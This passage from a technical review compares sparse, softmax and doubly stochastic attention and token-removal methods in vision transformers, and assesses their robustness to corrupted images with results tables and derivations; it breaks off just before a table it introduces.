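Few published tests compare the same vision transformer with softmax and with sparse attention on both clean and corrupted images. Other studies either use corrupted images but change much more than the sparsity of the attention, or change only the attention but use clean images. The evidence so far is fairly discouraging. Gains on corrupted images are often small or hard to attribute to sparsity, and removing tokens from an already trained model usually lowers accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

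### What a fair comparison needs

The sparse and softmax models need the same training. Many sparse methods train a published model further, which can raise accuracy by itself, so the softmax model should get the extra training too. The models should also have similar parameter counts and use similar amounts of computation, because larger networks tend to do better on both clean and corrupted images.

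Small differences call for repeated runs, because some of the reported gains are small enough to come from a different random seed.

Even a well-matched comparison may not show whether the zero attention weights caused the improvement. Sparse normalisers also sharpen the weights that remain, so a softmax model with a lower temperature is a useful control. Removing the same number of tokens at random is another useful control, because it tests whether the choice of tokens matters.

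### Sparse reconstruction

One early attempt took its inspiration from human vision, which copes well with noise and clutter. Shi, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*, replaced self-attention with a module called VARS, which rebuilds a layer's input from a small number of templates. Let $x$ be the input, $P$ a matrix whose columns are the templates, and $u$ the list of coefficients that set how much of each template to use. VARS looks for

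$$u^* = \underset{u}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{2}\|Pu - x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|u\|_1$$

and outputs $Pu^* + x$. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the total for every unit of coefficient. If using a template would reduce the error by less than $\lambda$ per unit, its best coefficient is exactly zero.

To find the coefficients, VARS starts from $u = P^\top x$, which measures how well each template matches the input, and repeats a shrinkage step:

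$$u \leftarrow S_{\lambda/L}\left(u - \frac{1}{L}\left(P^\top P u - P^\top x\right)\right), \qquad S_t(a) = \text{sign}(a)\max(|a| - t,\ 0)$$

The part inside the brackets moves the coefficients towards a better reconstruction. The function $S$ then shrinks each one towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. The constant $L$ is the largest singular value of $P^\top P$ and keeps the steps from overshooting.

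Suppose the templates don't overlap and have length one, so that $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix and $L = 1$. If the initial matches are (1.2, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1) and $\lambda = 0.3$, a single step gives the final answer, (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0). Overlapping templates need more steps, because once one template accounts for part of the input, less is left for the others.

Self-attention appears as a special case if one simplifies it. Use the same matrix for queries and keys, leave out the values and the normalisation, and approximate the similarity between tokens by $\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top$, where $\Phi(X)$ is a matrix computed from the tokens $X$. With the residual connection, the output is

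$$Z = \Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top X + X.$$

This is what VARS would output with $\Phi(X)$ as its templates if it used the initial matches without correction or shrinkage. Shi and colleagues describe it as one step of a process that VARS runs for longer and with a penalty. The comparison is helpful but leaves out softmax, the part of attention that entmax and top-k change. The zeros also have different meanings, because VARS drops templates, many of which turned out to be rough masks over the foreground or background, whereas sparse attention drops individual tokens for individual queries.

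Shi and colleagues tested VARS with templates learned from the whole dataset (static), with templates computed from each image (dynamic), and with both. They also modified the models they compared it with, adding convolutional layers at the input and replacing exact softmax attention with Performer, an approximation. The table shows the results for DeiT-Tiny and for RVT, a vision transformer designed for robustness. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except mCE, for which lower is better. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of ImageNet classes, and the attack column gives accuracy under adversarial perturbation.

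| Model | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Attack | ImageNet-A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeiT-Tiny, original | 72.2 | 71.1 | 32.6 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| DeiT-Tiny, modified | 74.7 | 67.0 | 34.5 | 21.7 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| With VARS, static | 73.7 | 69.8 | 36.8 | 24.8 | 10.8 | 4.9 |
| With VARS, both | 76.5 | 62.5 | 40.2 | 27.5 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| RVT, original | 78.4 | 58.2 | 43.7 | 30.0 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
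| RVT, modified | 77.6 | 60.4 | 41.7 | 28.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| With VARS, both | 78.4 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 11.4 | 13.4 |

In DeiT-Tiny, VARS with both kinds of template improved every score and needed only slightly more computation and parameters than the modified baseline. Clean error and mCE both fell by about 7% in relative terms, so VARS may have made the classifier better in general. The same relative reduction still prevents more mistakes on corrupted images, because the model makes more mistakes on them to begin with. The static version was worse than the baseline on clean images, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, despite having the same sparsity penalty.

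VARS lowered the modified RVT's mCE from 60.4% to 58.3%, but the original RVT, with exact softmax attention, already had 58.2%. Shi and colleagues attribute the modified model's weaker scores mainly to the Performer approximation, so VARS may have done little more than offset that loss. The largest reduction in mCE, from 65.9% to 57.4%, came in GFNet, which doesn't use self-attention. VARS also increased GFNet's computation by 46% and its parameters by 39%.

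The ablations also suggest that sparsity plays only a small role. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was similar with three to five shrinkage steps and lower with one or seven, but it hardly changed with the strength of the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$. If sparsity were the main source of the robustness, changing $\lambda$ would probably have affected accuracy more.

VARS made attention more selective. Shi and colleagues used RVT's attention maps to outline the objects in ordinary photographs. With VARS, the maps included less background (the false positive rate fell from 49% to 29%) but missed more of the object (the false negative rate rose from 4% to 9%). In one example with heavy snow, self-attention highlighted the snow and missed the aeroplane, which VARS still found, but Shi and colleagues didn't count how often this happens.

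### A learned controller of attention

Models can improve on corrupted images without sparse attention. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that compresses the attention scores, drawing on the idea from cognitive science that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention. An encoder turns the scores into a vector, the nearest entry from a learned codebook replaces that vector, and a decoder turns the entry back into scores. The model adds these reconstructed scores to the original ones and applies softmax as usual, so no token gets a weight of exactly zero.

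The codebook should give some protection against noise, because slightly different scores can map to the same entry. But the original scores, noise included, still go into the sum, so ASAC can only partly counteract that noise.

Saxena and colleagues trained small vision transformers from scratch with three random seeds, and widened the baseline's layers so that both models had almost the same number of parameters. The repeated runs make this comparison more careful than the VARS one, but the two networks differ in width as well as in the controller. ASAC was more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images, but only marginally better on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, where both models had low accuracy. It was also more accurate on the clean versions of both datasets, so its higher accuracy on corrupted images doesn't necessarily mean that corruption harmed it less.

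The gains were clearer on two artificial tasks with a distribution shift. In the first, the models learned to recognise equilateral triangles marked by filled circles and were then tested with markers of other shapes and sizes. In the second, they learned to recognise regular polygons with 3, 4 or 8 corners and noise on 5% of the background, and were then tested on polygons with 5, 6 or 7 corners and noise on 25%. The second task is closer to what sparse attention is supposed to help with, but it changes the noise and the number of corners together.

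ASAC had mixed results against adversarial perturbations. Under FGSM, an attack that changes the image in a single step, it did worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10 at every strength and better on pictures of clothing. On two other datasets it did better against weak attacks and worse against strong ones. Under PGD, which repeats such steps and is normally the stronger attack, ASAC did better on all four datasets. This pattern is a little suspicious because picking the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so PGD may have missed perturbations that would fool ASAC.

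### Removing tokens for good

Token removal is a stricter kind of selection than sparse attention, because later layers cannot attend to a removed token at all. With sparse attention, a token that one query ignores is still available to other queries and to later layers.

*SPOT* adds a small scoring network in each of layers 4, 7 and 10 of a 12-layer model. Each network scores a token using the token's own vector, the attention between it and the class token (an extra token used to make the prediction), and the mean and variance of the attention it gives to and receives from the other patches. It also uses similar statistics from earlier layers. At each of the three layers, the model keeps about 70% of the remaining tokens, so the number of patches falls from 196 to about 137, then 96, then 67.

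Several layers are used because attention in a single layer is a noisy guide to relevance. If each layer's attention equals a token's true relevance plus independent noise, averaging over $L$ layers divides the variance of the noise by $L$. But corruption probably makes the noise correlated across layers, since a damaged patch enters at the first layer and every later layer builds on it. Simple averaging also worked badly on clean images, where selecting tokens by their average attention from the class token gave 73.6% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for a learned scoring network that used only attention statistics.

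The ImageNet-C results are averages over all 19 corruptions at severity 3, with no breakdown by type. Computation is measured in GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations). Each cell lists the original model's value first, then the value with token removal.

| Model | GFLOPs | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Relative accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeiT-Tiny | 1.3 → 0.8 | 72.2 → 72.3 | 44.8 → 45.2 | 62.0 → 62.5 |
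| DeiT-Small | 4.6 → 3.0 | 79.8 → 79.7 | 57.8 → 58.0 | 72.4 → 72.8 |
| LV-ViT-Tiny | 2.9 → 2.0 | 79.1 → 77.6 | 50.8 → 49.6 | 64.2 → 63.9 |
| LV-ViT-Small | 6.6 → 4.5 | 83.3 → 83.1 | 60.3 → 61.0 | 72.4 → 73.4 |

Three of the four models became slightly more accurate on corrupted images while using about a third less computation. This is a good result for saving computation, but it is weak evidence that removing tokens makes a model robust. The differences are small, and the models with token removal were trained for 80 extra epochs, partly to imitate the original model's predictions. A fair baseline would have been the full model with the same extra training.

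### Removing tokens without retraining

Some methods remove tokens from a trained model without changing its parameters, so extra training can't explain any change in robustness. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, applied five of these methods to DeiT-Small and tested it on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5. Each method reduced computation by about 26%. The standard schedule removes the same number of tokens in every layer, while the late schedule does most of its removal near the end of the network.

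| Method | How it reduces tokens | Even removal (%) | Late removal (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Keeps every token | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| ToMe | Merges similar tokens | 38.0 | 39.2 |
| PiToMe | Merges similar tokens, with extra protection for others | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| ATC | Merges clusters of tokens | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| EViT | Keeps those the class token attends to most and fuses the rest | 36.0 | 38.5 |
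| ATS | Samples tokens according to their importance | 33.9 | 34.9 |

Every method lowered accuracy. With even removal, ToMe had 79.4% accuracy on clean images, about 0.4 points below the usual figure for DeiT-Small, but it lost 1.4 points on the corrupted images. This is the opposite of what the robustness hypothesis predicts. EViT, the method in the table most like top-k attention, lost 3.4 points.

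ToMe with even removal gave wrong answers for 8.5% of the images that the full model got right, or about 3.3% of all images. Since average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, it must also have given correct answers for nearly 2% of all images where the full model was wrong. Reducing tokens can evidently help with some corrupted images, but it did harm more often.

The late schedule shows that much of the harm depends on where in the network the removal happens. In a network of $L$ layers, it sets the number of tokens removed in layer $\ell$ to

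$$r(\ell) = R\,\frac{(\ell/L)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}(k/L)^2}$$

where $R$ is the total. Before rounding, this assigns about 69% of the removals in a 12-layer model to the last four layers. Removing a token late saves less computation, so Cha and colleagues removed more tokens in total to reach the same saving. The late schedule still did better with all five methods. For ToMe, its advantage over even removal grew from 0.3 points on clean images to 1.2 points at severity 5, and ranged from 0.2 points for elastic transformation to 2.5 points for impulse noise. Removing most tokens early was worse than removing them evenly.

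To find out why, Cha and colleagues removed tokens in one layer at a time and measured the relative change in the model's output,

$$D(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\|f^{(\ell)}(x) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the full model's output and $f^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the output after removal in layer $\ell$ only. Early removal changed the output over six times as much as late removal for every method and every corruption they checked. In a separate test, they added small random changes to the patch vectors inside the network. Changes in early layers grew more on their way to the output when the image was corrupted. A plausible reading is that corruption makes the network more sensitive to any disturbance, including the one that removing tokens creates.

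Another of their experiments bears on whether the ranking of tokens has to stay the same under corruption. They forced ToMe to merge the same tokens in a corrupted image as in the clean version. If bad merging choices caused most of the accuracy loss, this should have recovered most of it, but it recovered less than simply removing tokens later. So for merging, poor choices under corruption seem to be only part of the problem. The result may not apply to top-k attention, because ToMe merges similar tokens and does not assess their relevance.

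Results were better on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A. For three of the five models tested with late token removal, the version with fewer tokens was more accurate than the full one. Misleading backgrounds cause many of the errors on ImageNet-A, so this fits the idea that selecting tokens helps with distractors even when it doesn't help with corruption.

But selection can also favour the background. In the *Waterbirds* dataset, the background of each picture is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) compared image patches with the text describing the classes, and in every group of these pictures the background patches matched the text better than the bird did. A method that keeps the best-matching patches would keep the background and drop the bird. On portraits from the CelebA dataset, the ranking was reversed. How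 a method scores tokens also matters. In *Rényi Entropy* (2026), a new scoring rule raised a pruned model's average accuracy under distribution shift from 56.4% to 58.4% without retraining.

### When the full model gets the same training

A model might tolerate token removal better if it had been trained with it. Nguyen and Cheung (2026), in *When Token Compression Breaks*, tested this for segmentation, the task of labelling every part of an image. They fine-tuned all the models with the same recipe, including the one that kept all its tokens, and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five severities. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. CTS, a method designed for segmentation, merges neighbouring patches that probably belong to the same object.

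| Method | Reduction in computation | Clean score (%) | Corrupted score (%) | Share of clean score kept (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All tokens | None | 47.2 | 35.6 | 75 |
| ToMe | 1.4 times | 46.9 | 35.4 | 75 |
| ToMe | 2.6 times | 41.0 | 30.2 | 74 |
| ToMe | 3.7 times | 23.9 | 16.9 | 70 |
| CTS | 1.5 times | 46.0 | 34.8 | 76 |
| CTS | 2.6 times | 44.1 | 33.7 | 76 |
| CTS | 3.4 times | 42.2 | 32.7 | 78 |

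None of the token-reduction methods beat the full model on corrupted images from ADE20K or a street-scene dataset. Light merging barely lowered scores, while heavy merging with ToMe severely degraded the model even on clean images. On corrupted images, CTS kept a slightly larger share of its clean score than the full model did, but it still scored lower. The only compressed model to beat the full model on corrupted ADE20K images (36.3% against 35.6%) kept every token and used a smaller network.

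Nguyen and Cheung don't report repeated runs, which matters little for the large drops but makes the smallest differences uncertain. Segmentation is also an especially hard test for token removal because the model has to label the background too. Still, they fine-tuned the full model in the same way as the others, which *SPOT* did not do, and the gain on corrupted images disappeared.

### Changing only the normaliser

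None of these experiments isolates the effect of zero attention weights. Zohra and colleagues came closest with the CLIP experiments described earlier, which changed only the normaliser in the last layer and included controls for temperature and random removal.

They also varied how the layer computes its attention scores. Ordinary attention compares queries with keys. Comparing queries with queries, or values with values, makes patches attend more to similar patches. The table gives segmentation scores on three datasets, first with softmax and then with entmax at $\alpha = 1.2$.

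| CLIP model and scores | Pascal VOC (%) | Pascal Context (%) | ADE20K (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smaller, query with key | 13.35 → 23.25 | 8.11 → 10.28 | 1.74 → 2.16 |
| Smaller, query with query | 33.21 → 42.58 | 21.77 → 27.77 | 5.69 → 12.90 |
| Smaller, value with value | 45.27 → 42.52 | 28.43 → 27.02 | 13.20 → 12.72 |
| Larger, value with value | 24.55 → 30.92 | 16.33 → 20.23 | 6.19 → 9.96 |

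Entmax more than doubled the score for query-with-query attention on ADE20K. It lowered all three scores for value-with-value attention in the smaller model, where attention was already concentrated and entmax removed some useful weight. In the larger model, value-with-value attention was more spread out and entmax helped. The benefit for query-with-query attention in the smaller model grew with the number of patches, from 6.7 points on small Pascal VOC images to 9.4 points on images twice as wide and high. This increase is consistent with entmax countering the dilution of softmax weights.

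In the smaller model, better attention scores mattered more than a better normaliser, as softmax with value-with-value scores beat every entmax variant on all three datasets. Entmax worked best when Zohra and colleagues applied it to only the last one or two layers with a moderate $\alpha$, because stronger settings began to remove relevant patches.

Su used the same training protocol for softmax and for entmax in every layer, and also found that entmax improved segmentation on two other datasets, from 19.9% to 22.0% on ADE20K and from 36.8% to 37.9% on street scenes. Spare tokens, which had nearly matched entmax's gain in ImageNet accuracy, slightly lowered both scores. Entmax reduced the error by less than 1% on three tests of estimating depth from a single picture. With only one training run per method, the depth results could easily be chance, but the segmentation results all favor entmax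 and the gains are larger.

Both studies tested distractors on clean images, and their results could change in either direction under corruption. Noise might spread attention more widely, giving entmax more to remove, or it might push the wrong patches above the threshold. Guo and colleagues suspect that attention focused on a few tokens is especially fragile under corruption, and entmax could make that worse.

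*Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of attention in vision transformers on corrupted versions of small image datasets. Doubly stochastic attention, which also fixes the total attention each token receives, withstood corruption best. The comparison did not include top-k attention, sparsemax or entmax, but it would not be difficult to test them in the same way.

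## Can attention be too concentrated?

The case for sparse attention starts from the idea that softmax spreads weight too widely. But Guo and colleagues reported in 2023 that most of the attention in the vision transformers they examined already went to a few tokens. Noise could completely change which image patches received attention, and training the models to spread it out made them more robust. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because attention can be concentrated in two ways, and sparse attention acts directly on only one.

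### Token overfocusing

A layer's attention weights form a matrix called the attention map, with a row for each token that gives attention and a column for each token that receives it. Guo and colleagues mainly studied FAN-B-Hybrid, one of the "fully attentional networks" that *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) introduced. These networks were among the most robust vision transformers at the time, and they use self-attention both to mix tokens and to process the entries within token vectors.

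In the last layer, the map of 196 × 196 attention weights had a few dark vertical stripes and was nearly empty elsewhere, because nearly all tokens attended to the same few tokens. Guo and colleagues call this token overfocusing. They also found it in DeiT and RVT, where it was more severe in the middle and deep layers than in the early ones. Different heads tended to focus on the same tokens too. The maps of two heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.63, where 1 means the same pattern.

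Gaussian noise moved the stripes to other columns of the attention map. Guo and colleagues argue that the whole layer is fragile because every token relies on the same few sources, so a change in those sources affects every token.

The stripes may instead be harmless. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes background patches, often near the edge of the image, that attract a lot of attention from other tokens whatever the image contains. Their activations vary little between images, so they behave like a constant that the network adds to every token. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere, and these patches may be a place where it does no harm. Such a stripe would reduce accuracy only if noise altered the patch's values or moved the attention to a patch with different content. Guo and colleagues show that attention moves, but their maps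 can't show how much of the lost accuracy this movement causes.

### Sparse rows and crowded columns

The stripes combine two properties that are easy to run together. A row can be sparse, meaning that one token attends to few others. Columns can also be crowded, meaning that many tokens attend to the same ones. Here are two attention maps for four tokens:

$$A_{\text{crowded}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{balanced}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

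Both maps have two nonzero weights in every row, so the maps are equally sparse. But the columns of the crowded map sum to 2, 2, 0 and 0, while each column of the balanced map sums to 1.

The column total $c_j = \sum_i a_{ij}$ measures how much the layer depends on token $j$. If noise changes that token's value by $e$ and the weights stay the same, the changes in all the outputs add up to $c_j e$. In the crowded map, damage to token 1 therefore does twice as much harm as in the balanced map, and damage to token 4 does none. Because every row sums to one, the column totals average one. Spreading attention across columns thus reduces the worst-case harm from a single damaged token, but not the average harm.

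It helps more when noise affects every token and a later layer combines the results. Suppose each value has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each output then has variance $\sigma^2/2$ in both maps. In the crowded map, however, all four outputs contain the same error, so averaging them leaves the variance at $\sigma^2/2$. In the balanced map, averaging them reduces it to $\sigma^2/4$. For $n$ tokens the variance of the average is

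$$\sigma^2 \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\frac{c_j}{n}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest when all column totals are equal.

This assumes all four tokens are worth averaging. If tokens 3 and 4 are background, the crowded map correctly leaves them out, and balancing the columns adds distractors to the average.

### Pooling neighbours and separating rows

Guo and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, token-aware average pooling (TAP), averages each token with its neighbours before self-attention. It has several parallel branches. One leaves the token unchanged, and the others average over neighbours at increasing distances. A small network sets the branch weights for each token. This lets a patch with little information of its own gain useful information from nearby patches.

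Adapting the neighbourhood to each token worked better than using a fixed one. Averaging every token over a fixed 3 × 3 area lowered FAN's mCE from 46.1% to 45.6%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 83.9% to 83.6%. TAP, which adapts the neighbourhood, lowered mCE to 44.9% and raised clean accuracy to 84.3%.

Part of TAP's benefit may come from noise reduction rather than from less overfocusing, since averaging neighbouring patches reduces random noise before the model computes any attention scores. The results for individual corruptions fit this explanation. TAP reduced errors on all three kinds of noise but increased them on defocus blur and frosted-glass blur, where further averaging is less likely to help.

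The other remedy, the attention diversification loss (ADL), is a training penalty on rows that resemble each other. For each row $A_i$ of a map with $N$ tokens, it first sets every weight below $2/N$ to zero, which gives $\hat{A}_i$. Otherwise, the many tiny softmax weights would make even very different rows look alike. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between each row and the mean row $\bar{A}$:

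$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\hat{A}_i \cdot \bar{A}}{\|\hat{A}_i\|\,\|\bar{A}\|}$$

The training loss is the usual loss plus the average of this quantity over all layers. Comparing each row with the mean avoids comparing every pair of rows.

The crowded map above has the maximum penalty of 1, and the balanced map has 0.71. A map in which each token attends only to itself has 0.5. More generally, if all column totals are equal and no weight falls below the threshold, the formula simplifies to

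$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{N}}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the effective number of tokens that token $i$ attends to, which is 2 for every row of the balanced map. With 196 tokens, the penalty is about 0.51 if each row spreads its weight evenly over 50 tokens and 0.07 if each row puts it all on one. Among maps with equal column totals, ADL therefore favours sparser rows.

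This helps explain what Guo and colleagues saw when they trained with ADL alone. The attention map became roughly diagonal, with each token attending mostly to itself. Attention also became much more stable under noise, but a token that always attends to itself will look stable whether or not it attends to anything relevant. Adding TAP widened the diagonal to include nearby patches. In the last layer of the combined model, two of the eight heads followed this local pattern and the other six attended across the image. The average similarity between heads fell from 0.63 to 0.27.

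### Results on corrupted images

Guo and colleagues trained the models for 300 epochs, closely following the original settings. The table includes the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P, where lower is better, as with mCE.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) | Flip rate (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 | 46.1 | 31.3 | 39.6 | 52.7 |
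| With TAP | 84.3 | 44.9 | 30.3 | 41.0 | 53.9 |
| With ADL | 84.0 | 44.4 | 29.8 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| With both | 84.3 | 43.7 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 54.6 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 | 46.8 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| With both | 83.1 | 44.7 | 29.6 | 32.7 | 50.2 |

The result for ADL alone is the most informative because ADL lowered FAN's mCE by 1.7 points while barely changing clean accuracy, so a general improvement in classification would not explain the gain. ADL also adds no parameters, and no computation after training. Using both remedies lowered mCE by 1.9 points in DeiT-B and 2.5 in Swin-B. Guo and colleagues report one result per model, with no spread across random seeds, but improvements in four architectures are unlikely to be due to chance.

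The gains varied by type of corruption. With both remedies, FAN's corruption error fell from 40.1% to 33.9% on Gaussian noise but only from 51.6% to 51.3% on defocus blur, and it rose slightly on elastic distortion. ADL's improvement in mCE also depended on the threshold, shrinking from 1.7 points to 0.6 when the cutoff was $3/N$ instead of $2/N$. Guo and colleagues compared these settings on ImageNet-C itself, so the mCE figures may slightly overstate the improvement.

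That concern applies less to their segmentation results. They fine-tuned FAN to label street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. With both remedies, the score rose by 0.7 points on clean images (82.2% to 82.9%) and by 2.4 points on synthetic corruptions (67.3% to 69.7%). On ACDC, which consists of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, it rose by 3.0 points (60.6% to 63.6%). ADL alone accounted for 2.1 of the 2.4 points gained on synthetic corruptions and 2.5 of the 3.0 points gained on ACDC.

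### Does separating the rows explain the gain?

ADL improves robustness in these models, but it changes the whole course of training, so the improvement may not come from the attention map itself. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested the link more directly with small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Ponnock trained three models from scratch, three from the weights of a pretrained "teacher", and three from random weights while teaching them to copy the teacher's attention maps. Ponnock then measured the spread of attention within a row (its entropy) separately from the similarity between rows (the ADL formula).

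| Training | Entropy within rows | Similarity between rows | Similarity of clean and corrupted attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copied attention maps | 3.61 | 0.468 | 0.810 |
| Teacher's weights | 4.14 | 0.513 | 0.742 |
| From scratch | 4.34 | 0.584 | 0.750 |

The models with the narrowest attention rows also had the most varied rows. The question of whether their attention was "overfocused" would therefore have no single answer, so Ponnock treats sharpness and redundancy as separate properties.

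These models also had the most stable attention under corruption, but they weren't the most robust, so stable attention is evidently not enough for stable predictions. After full training, they kept about 71% of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 75% for the one model tested with the teacher's weights and 72% for the one trained from scratch.

Ponnock then added ADL at four strengths to the models that copied attention. At the highest strength, similarity between rows fell by 0.025, while the entropy within rows hardly changed. Ponnock tested robustness by comparing models of about equal clean accuracy on four natural shifts, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Average relative accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.8 percentage points, with no trend as ADL became stronger. On ImageNet-C, a model with the strongest ADL kept 69.5% of its clean accuracy, compared with 70.7%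 for a fully trained model from the same seed without ADL.

This doesn't refute Guo and colleagues, because Ponnock's models already had varied rows, which left ADL less to correct, and three seeds are too few to exclude an effect of a few points. The networks were also smaller, and most of the tests used natural shifts instead of corruptions. But another of Ponnock's results is a reason for caution in crediting the attention map. Training one model for 300 epochs instead of stopping at 145 raised its relative accuracy on ImageNet-C from 64.5% to 70.7% with almost no change in the similarity between rows, so something other than where the model attended must have improved.

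### Capping the attention a token receives

Doubly stochastic attention keeps queries from crowding onto the same few tokens by fixing the total weight each token receives at 1. *Sinkformers* (2021) replaced softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which starts from the exponentials of the scores and alternately rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix until each row and column sums to 1.

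Suppose two queries both prefer token 1, with scores of (2, 0) and (1, 0). Softmax gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & 0.12 \\ 0.73 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{while Sinkhorn's algorithm converges to} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & 0.38 \\ 0.38 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second query's scores favour token 1, but the first query's scores favour it more strongly, so the second query now puts most of its weight on token 2. This is useful if token 1 is unreliable and harmful if token 2 is irrelevant.

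Doubly stochastic attention computed with Sinkhorn's algorithm isn't sparse, because all the weights remain positive. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) compares its effect to raising the entropy of the weights. In an example with a handwritten digit, softmax concentrated attention on a few tokens, while Sinkhorn's algorithm spread it more evenly. But a doubly stochastic matrix can be sparse. The sparsest are permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. *Sparse Sinkhorn Attention* (2020) learns relaxed versions of these matrices.

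Balanced columns also don't guarantee varied rows. A 4×4 attention map in which every weight is ¼ is doubly stochastic, yet its rows are identical. This may explain why *Sinkformers* found that softmax attention became more nearly doubly stochastic during training in several transformers, while Ponnock found that training for classification made rows more alike.

### Five kinds of attention in fog

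Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues compared doubly stochastic attention with four alternatives in vision transformers trained on small datasets. The alternatives were softmax attention; sigmoid attention, which computes each weight from its own score without making the weights sum to one; cosine attention, which compares only the directions of queries and keys; and linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a function that requires less computation. They added fog to the training images, the test images or both. The table compares softmax with doubly stochastic attention, with relative accuracy in brackets.

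| Dataset | Images with fog | Softmax accuracy (%) | Doubly stochastic accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| | Training | 81.0 (91.4) | 81.0 (92.0) |
| | Test | 67.0 (75.6) | 67.2 (76.4) |
| | Both | 81.5 (92.0) | 84.0 (95.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 65.0 | 59.2 |
| | Training | 49.0 (75.4) | 46.0 (77.7) |
| | Test | 33.5 (51.5) | 29.0 (49.0) |
| | Both | 52.0 (80.0) | 48.5 (81.9) |
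| Imagenette | None | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| | Training | 70.0 (90.9) | 68.5 (91.0) |
| | Test | 63.0 (81.8) | 63.5 (84.3) |
| | Both | 73.0 (94.8) | 75.2 (99.9) |

Doubly stochastic attention had the highest relative accuracy of the five attention types in eight of the nine foggy settings. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.1 points over softmax with foggy training images on Imagenette, and each result comes from a single training run. On CIFAR-100, softmax was still the better choice because its absolute accuracy was higher in every setting.

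The networks also differed in more than their attention, because Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues tuned each type separately. On Imagenette, the doubly stochastic model had token vectors twice as long as the softmax model's and feed-forward layers eight times as wide, which could account for its 99.9%. The CIFAR-100 comparison is the fairest of the three because the two models had the same size and training settings. It includes the only setting in which doubly stochastic attention had the lower relative accuracy, where the models trained on clean images and were tested on foggy ones. That setting is also the closest to ImageNet-C, since the other two settings let the model train on foggy images.

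Linear attention had an accuracy of 1% on CIFAR-10 after training on foggy images. With ten classes, guessing gives about 10%, so this looks like failed training rather than a lack of robustness. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues mention unstable gradients. On Imagenette, linear attention trained on foggy images without trouble and reached 73% on foggy test images.

The researchers report results only for fog, which they switched to after early tests with Gaussian noise showed little difference between the five types. Guo and colleagues instead saw the largest improvements on noise, while ADL alone made FAN slightly worse in fog, raising its corruption error from 37.0% to 37.9%. Both studies favour spreading attention, but they disagree on which corruptions it helps with.

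### When rows narrow under distribution shift

Rows can also become too narrow regardless of what happens in the columns. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) studied this without images or noise in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers to predict a curve's height at a new position from a list of points on the curve. Two points determine a straight line, and the models' predictions for straight lines were almost perfect as long as the slope and intercept stayed between −1 and 1, as in training.

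When the new position was far outside the training range, attention narrowed sharply. At up to nine times that range, the effective number of tokens the query attended to in the first layer ($m_i$, as above) fell to about 1.8 on average. In a simplified layer without normalisation, this happens because the scores for the listed points grow in proportion to the query's value, so a larger query acts like a lower softmax temperature.

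If narrow attention caused the errors, flattening it should reduce them. Naim and colleagues tried this and several other changes. The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines as the range of slopes and intercepts grows.

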